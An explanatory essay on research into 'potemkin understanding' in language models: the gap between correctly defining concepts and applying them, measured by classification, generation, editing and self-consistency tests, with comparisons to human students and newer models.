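Someone who can define a haiku as a three-line poem of five, seven and five syllables can usually also recognise a haiku, write one, and repair one that has a syllable too many. Teachers rely on this when they test pupils' understanding by asking for a definition. A correct definition is weaker evidence that a language model can apply the concept, because the definition is common and the model could reproduce it from its training text without being able to do anything else with the concept.

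Tests of invariance check whether a model's answers match when a question is paraphrased or translated. They can't settle whether the model applies the concepts it can define. A model could answer every paraphrase of "What is a haiku?" correctly and still misjudge whether a poem is a haiku, or write one that doesn't fit its own definition. Defining, judging and writing a haiku are different tasks, but a model's responses should be consistent across them because all three depend on what a haiku is. On inferential-role accounts, connections like these are much of what it takes to have the concept.

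### Keystone questions

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues explain why a short exam can test a person's understanding. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways, and their mistakes follow a pattern. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

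They make the argument precise as follows:

1. X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples.
2. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string in X a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct.
3. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, including their misunderstandings.
4. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation get entirely right. If f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.
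5. F_l is the set of interpretations that language models can have. If F_l = F_h, keystone questions are a valid test for models too.
6. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every question in a keystone set right but f ≠ f*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements built to impress visitors.

Suppose people made only two mistakes about haikus:

| | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem |
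|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | haiku | not a haiku | not a haiku |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | not a haiku | haiku | not a haiku |
| Person who accepts any three lines | haiku | haiku | haiku |
| Imagined model | haiku | not a haiku | haiku |

Both mistaken people accept the 5-8-5 poem, so anyone who rejects it must have the correct interpretation. The model rejects it but accepts the 4-4-4 poem, and no person in the example would do both.

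The condition in the fifth step is stronger than necessary. If models could make only some of the mistakes people make, F_l would be smaller than F_h and the exam would still work. In the argument, each system also has one fixed verdict on each string, but a model's verdict can change when a tester rewords the question. Neither qualification changes the main point that an exam designed to catch human mistakes may miss mistakes that people don't make.

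### Seven models and 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystone questions. They asked seven models to define 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, and graded the answers themselves. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL 72B. The models' definitions were correct in 94.2% of cases, or about 211 of 224.

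The models then had to use the concepts they had correctly defined. In the classification task, they judged whether something was an example, such as whether a Reddit post showed the sunk cost fallacy. In the generation task, they wrote an example that met extra requirements, such as a haiku about friendship containing the word "shield". In the editing task, they changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

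The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong. Guessing would get half the classification questions right, so for that task the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers:

potemkin rate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

A classification rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing, which gets half the answers wrong. The overall rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The rates for generation and editing are the shares of wrong answers.

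| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

One table in the published paper gives 0.44 as the overall classification rate. That must be a mistake, since every model's rate is higher.

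*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling the failure rates makes them look worse, and halves them all. Halving is right for classification but wrong for the other two tasks. For example, Gemini's failure rate for generation in game theory is 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which is possible only if every answer was wrong. So the models failed to write or edit an example in about two cases out of five, not the one in five that halving gives.

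### A rhyme scheme defined and broken

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then received a four-line poem with the last word missing from the third line, "Lies a lonely cat, sitting ___". The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost".

The missing word has to rhyme with "out", as "about" does. GPT-4o had stated the rhyming rule but chose "soft". When asked separately whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

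But "soft" sounds similar to "frost" and "lost", which end the neighbouring lines. GPT-4o may have been looking for a rhyme and matched the wrong lines, as a hurried person might. Another example from the paper allows a similar explanation. After correctly defining an anapest as two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one, a model had to add something to "Further" to make an anapest. It answered "than before". This is wrong because the whole phrase has five syllables, but "than before" is itself an anapest, so the model had produced an instance of the concept in the wrong place. The question was also poor, because "further" is stressed on its first syllable and so cannot begin an anapest.

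### When a model rejects its own examples

A model that fails to apply its definition might have a wrong but stable idea of the concept, or no stable idea at all. For example, someone who consistently believes that haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write incorrect ones and then judge them correct. To test for instability, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In separate queries, they asked each model whether each item it had written was an example.

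They doubled these rates too, so the overall score of 0.22 means that models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%, DeepSeek-V3 in 6%, DeepSeek-R1 in 2% and o3-mini in 1%. In game theory, Claude contradicted itself slightly more than half the time, about as often as if it had judged its own examples at random.

The models that reason before answering were much more stable. DeepSeek-R1 rarely rejected its own examples, yet it failed 52% of the editing tasks. This doesn't necessarily mean that it had stable misconceptions, because it could choose easy examples when it wrote its own but not in the editing tasks.

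A further procedure applied the idea to MMLU, a large set of exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade the answers. They also had it insert a subtle error into each answer and grade the result. In one case, a Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

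The grades differed from what they should have been about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model can also wrongly approve its own mistakes. It isn't a strict lower bound, because the model was told to accept an answer only if the reasoning was also completely correct. It could therefore reject a right answer for a careless explanation without misunderstanding the concept.

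### Sound, counting and search

Many of the tasks require more than the concept, and failure rates vary so much between subjects that these other requirements must cause some of the failures. The table shows the average share of wrong answers across the seven models, without the doubling.

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
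| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models were much better at judging examples than at producing them. In one generation task, they had to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes that can't be changed to benefit one player without hurting the other. A person who understood Pareto optimality perfectly would still need paper and several attempts. Each model also wrote only one example per concept, so Gemini's failure rate of 100% is based on at most nine answers.

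For psychological biases, the order was reversed. The models were good at inventing a person with a given bias but often disagreed with experts about whether the author of a Reddit post had one. Three psychologists judged each post, and their majority view counted as the correct answer, so some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable in unclear cases.

Rhyme depends on how words sound, but models receive text as tokens, which often don't correspond to syllables. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) connects this to difficulties with rhyme and syllable counts. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) tested Claude models, GPT-4o and openly available models on rhyme in Modern Greek. Almost none of the poems they wrote alone were valid, but 73.1% were valid when a program with fixed pronunciation rules checked each draft and sent it back for correction.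 The program can't have taught the models what a rhyme is, so much of the original failure came from lacking information about how words sound. Someone deaf from birth might also explain rhyme perfectly and still choose the wrong word.

Models also have trouble carrying out long procedures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when following it. Letting an ordinary program run the algorithm avoids these mistakes. A model that can write a program to find Pareto-optimal outcomes has applied the concept, even if it can't do the search itself.

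Difficulty with counting or sound does not explain every failure. GPT-4o correctly said that an uncle is the brother of a nephew's parent. When asked about a family of five, it then wrongly said that the family included an uncle and a nephew, although the description mentioned no child of either brother. That question involves hardly any counting and no sound.

### People who can state a rule but not apply it

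The LessWrong post also argues that people can define a concept without understanding it, since students memorise definitions to pass exams. Physics teachers have good evidence of this. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced a test that describes everyday situations and includes common misconceptions among the possible answers. In 1998 Hestenes reported that nearly 80% of students could state Newton's third law at the start of an introductory course, but fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end. *Newton's Third Law of Motion* (Zahopoulos, 2016) found that even graduate engineering students couldn't apply the law correctly in most situations.

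Newton's third law says that when two things push on each other, the forces are equal and opposite. Many students who can recite it still think that a lorry hitting a small car exerts the greater force. So asking for the definition isn't a keystone question for this concept, even for people. We would still say that these students have the concept of force, but a mistaken conception of it.

The physics students' answers do support the claim that people's mistakes have a pattern. Hestenes and colleagues trace the mistakes to a well-established system of commonsense beliefs, and a student who is wrong about the lorry will probably also be wrong about an adult bumping into a child. GPT-4o's answers about "soft" and "out" don't fit any such belief.

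But people aren't always coherent either. In 1989 Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus found that students often defined a mathematical function one way and used a different idea to decide whether something was a function. Education researchers have also found students using contradictory ideas of the same concept in different contexts, which they call compartmentalization. Whether models are less coherent than people is therefore a question of degree, and Mancoridis and colleagues can't answer it because they didn't give their questions to any people. They reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the mistakes in their examples, but they chose those examples to illustrate this.

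A similar gap appears in mathematics. *CORE* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o failed a problem because of a conceptual error, it could usually still explain the concept fully and accurately. We can't tell whether this is unusual without knowing how many students who fail the same problems can also state the concept correctly.

### Asking for more than a definition

If a definition is too easy a test, testers can add questions to the keystone set. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this by requiring a correct definition and k correct classifications, then checking whether the model answered ten more classification questions correctly. Models succeeded on 19% of the concepts when k was 0 and on 40% when k was 4. The researchers call this gain modest and conclude that adding a few questions doesn't fix the exam.

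Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that was right 91% of the time would meet it only about 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39) if its errors were independent, and a fairly reliable person might fail it too.

If every classification had the same 72.5% chance of being right, a model would get ten in a row only 4% of the time. The actual figure was 19%, which suggests that the errors were concentrated in certain concepts. The models probably applied some concepts almost perfectly and others little better than by guessing, so an average over all 32 concepts describes neither group well.

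### Newer models

All seven models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the 32-concept test on the leading models of late 2026. *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) gives some reason to expect better results from them. It had language models write an explanation of a topic, turn it into questions, and answer them. The models did worse on the questions than their explanations suggested, but those with higher scores on a standard exam also tended to do better on the questions, though the correlation was moderate.

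Newer models still show a gap between stating a rule and using it. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out the rules of an altered physical world and then use them. Only 6 of 15 runs passed every stage. Claude failed two of its five runs, both times because it stated a rule correctly and then dropped or distorted it when rewriting the rules for use. Gemini usually went wrong earlier, while working out the rules, so most of its failures are weak evidence about whether it can apply a rule it already has. With five runs per model, the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

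*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on a market in which competing sellers choose where to set up, like ice-cream vendors on a beach. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in 19% to 33% of cases, depending on the instructions, but carried it out only once in 135. Under one set of instructions, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out equally often, and the researchers concluded that the gap between description and action had closed.

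Equal average scores for describing a strategy and following it don't show that a model follows the strategies it describes correctly. The same results include a figure of 14.8%, apparently the share of cases in which GPT-5-mini described the strategy correctly but didn't follow it. With 27 cases, that would mean seven correct descriptions and seven correct moves, but only three cases with both. More than half of its correct descriptions would then have been paired with a wrong move. Similarly, a model's overall accuracy can stay the same when testers paraphrase questions, even though its results on individual questions change.

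### One model as writer and judge

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the self-contradiction test to newer models and many more concepts. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large on 491 concepts. In each of 12 tests, a model first produced something with a given property, and then judged or solved it in a separate query. The researchers measured how often the two responses agreed, and corrected for chance:

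corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. These are six of the tests, with average scores for all ten models:

| What the model had to produce | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|
| A valid example of a concept | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 0.67 |
| A right answer with a correct explanation | 0.66 |
| A right answer with a wrong explanation | 0.58 |
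| A multiple-choice question to which the answer is "none of the above" | 0.40 |
| A right answer with an incomplete explanation | −0.08 |

In the "none of the above" test, a model might start with the question "What is 3 + 5?" and the options 8, 9, 10 and 11. It could change the sum to 3 + 15, which makes all four options wrong, and add "none of the above", which it should then choose. If it chooses one of the original options instead, the mistake may be in how it changed the question or in how it answered, since it may have accidentally left that option correct.

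Little of the disagreement can be random. When the researchers ran 200 cases five times each, on average 92% of a case's runs gave its most common result. Models from 2025 therefore still had trouble recognising some of their own invalid examples as invalid, although they rarely rejected their valid ones.

However, a model can agree with itself without having a stable concept. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that strengthened the correlation between how likely a model is to produce an answer and how highly it rates that answer. The correlation rose by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method, and the ratings didn't get worse. After such training, agreement between a model's answers and its ratings is weaker evidence that both come from one concept.

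Disagreement can also come from incomplete learning. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts and found a reliable gap between producing a fact and recognising it, but only within a certain range of exposure to the fact. A model that can judge an answer it can't yet produce may have only partly learned the fact.

### Why more agreement can come with more mistakes

People increasingly use models to check their own work, so agreement sounds desirable. To see whether it goes with reliability, Mancoridis and Hitzig used a set of realistic medical cases in which doctors had confirmed that models made mistakes. For 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, they measured how often the model repeated the known mistakes (Y), its accuracy on medical exam questions (A) and its corrected agreement with itself (C). They then fitted the equation

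log[E(Y) / (1 − E(Y))] = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C.

The estimate of β₂ was 1.116, so greater agreement was associated with more mistakes. If two models had equal exam accuracy but agreement scores of 0.6 and 0.8, the odds of a mistake would be about 25% higher for the model with the higher score. If the model scoring 0.6 repeated half of the mistakes, the model scoring 0.8 would repeat about 56%.

This result compares only ten models, and it is barely statistically significant when the calculation allows for that small number (p = 0.036). Within a single model the relationship almost disappears (estimate 0.147, standard error 0.334), so a hospital couldn't use these scores to find out which medical topics its chatbot handles badly.

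A model's agreement with itself doesn't protect against mistakes, because the same misconception can affect both its answer and its judgment of that answer. A model that has learned that haikus have 5-8-5 syllables will approve its own bad ones, and a model with a wrong concept of when chest pain is urgent will approve its own bad advice. But a model with a correct concept would agree with itself just as often, so shared misconceptions don't explain why the models that agreed with themselves more made more mistakes.

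A tendency to say "yes" could explain this. In at least eight of the 12 tests, answering "yes" counts as agreement, even when the question is whether an explanation is wrong. A model that says "yes" too readily would look consistent, and might also accept a misleading detail in a medical case. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency.

One test makes this explanation more plausible. The association became much weaker without the test of incomplete explanations. Mancoridis and Hitzig connect that test to triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, where models often give roughly the right advice but leave out a warning or a follow-up step. Yet a model scores well on the test by recognising that its explanation is incomplete, which ought to help it notice a missing warning. If the high scores came partly from saying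 "yes" to everything, the association would no longer be puzzling. Testers could check this by making "no" the correct answer to half the questions, for example by showing a model its complete explanation and asking whether anything is missing.

Agreement also does not show whether the model's uses of a concept have a common cause. To test that, researchers could change one use and see whether the others also change. For example, they could fine-tune a model only on the statement that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, then ask it to write, judge and correct haikus. If its poems and judgments changed to match, they would depend on the same information as its definition. If only the definition changed, the model would have learned a new statement about haikus without changing how it writes, judges or corrects them.
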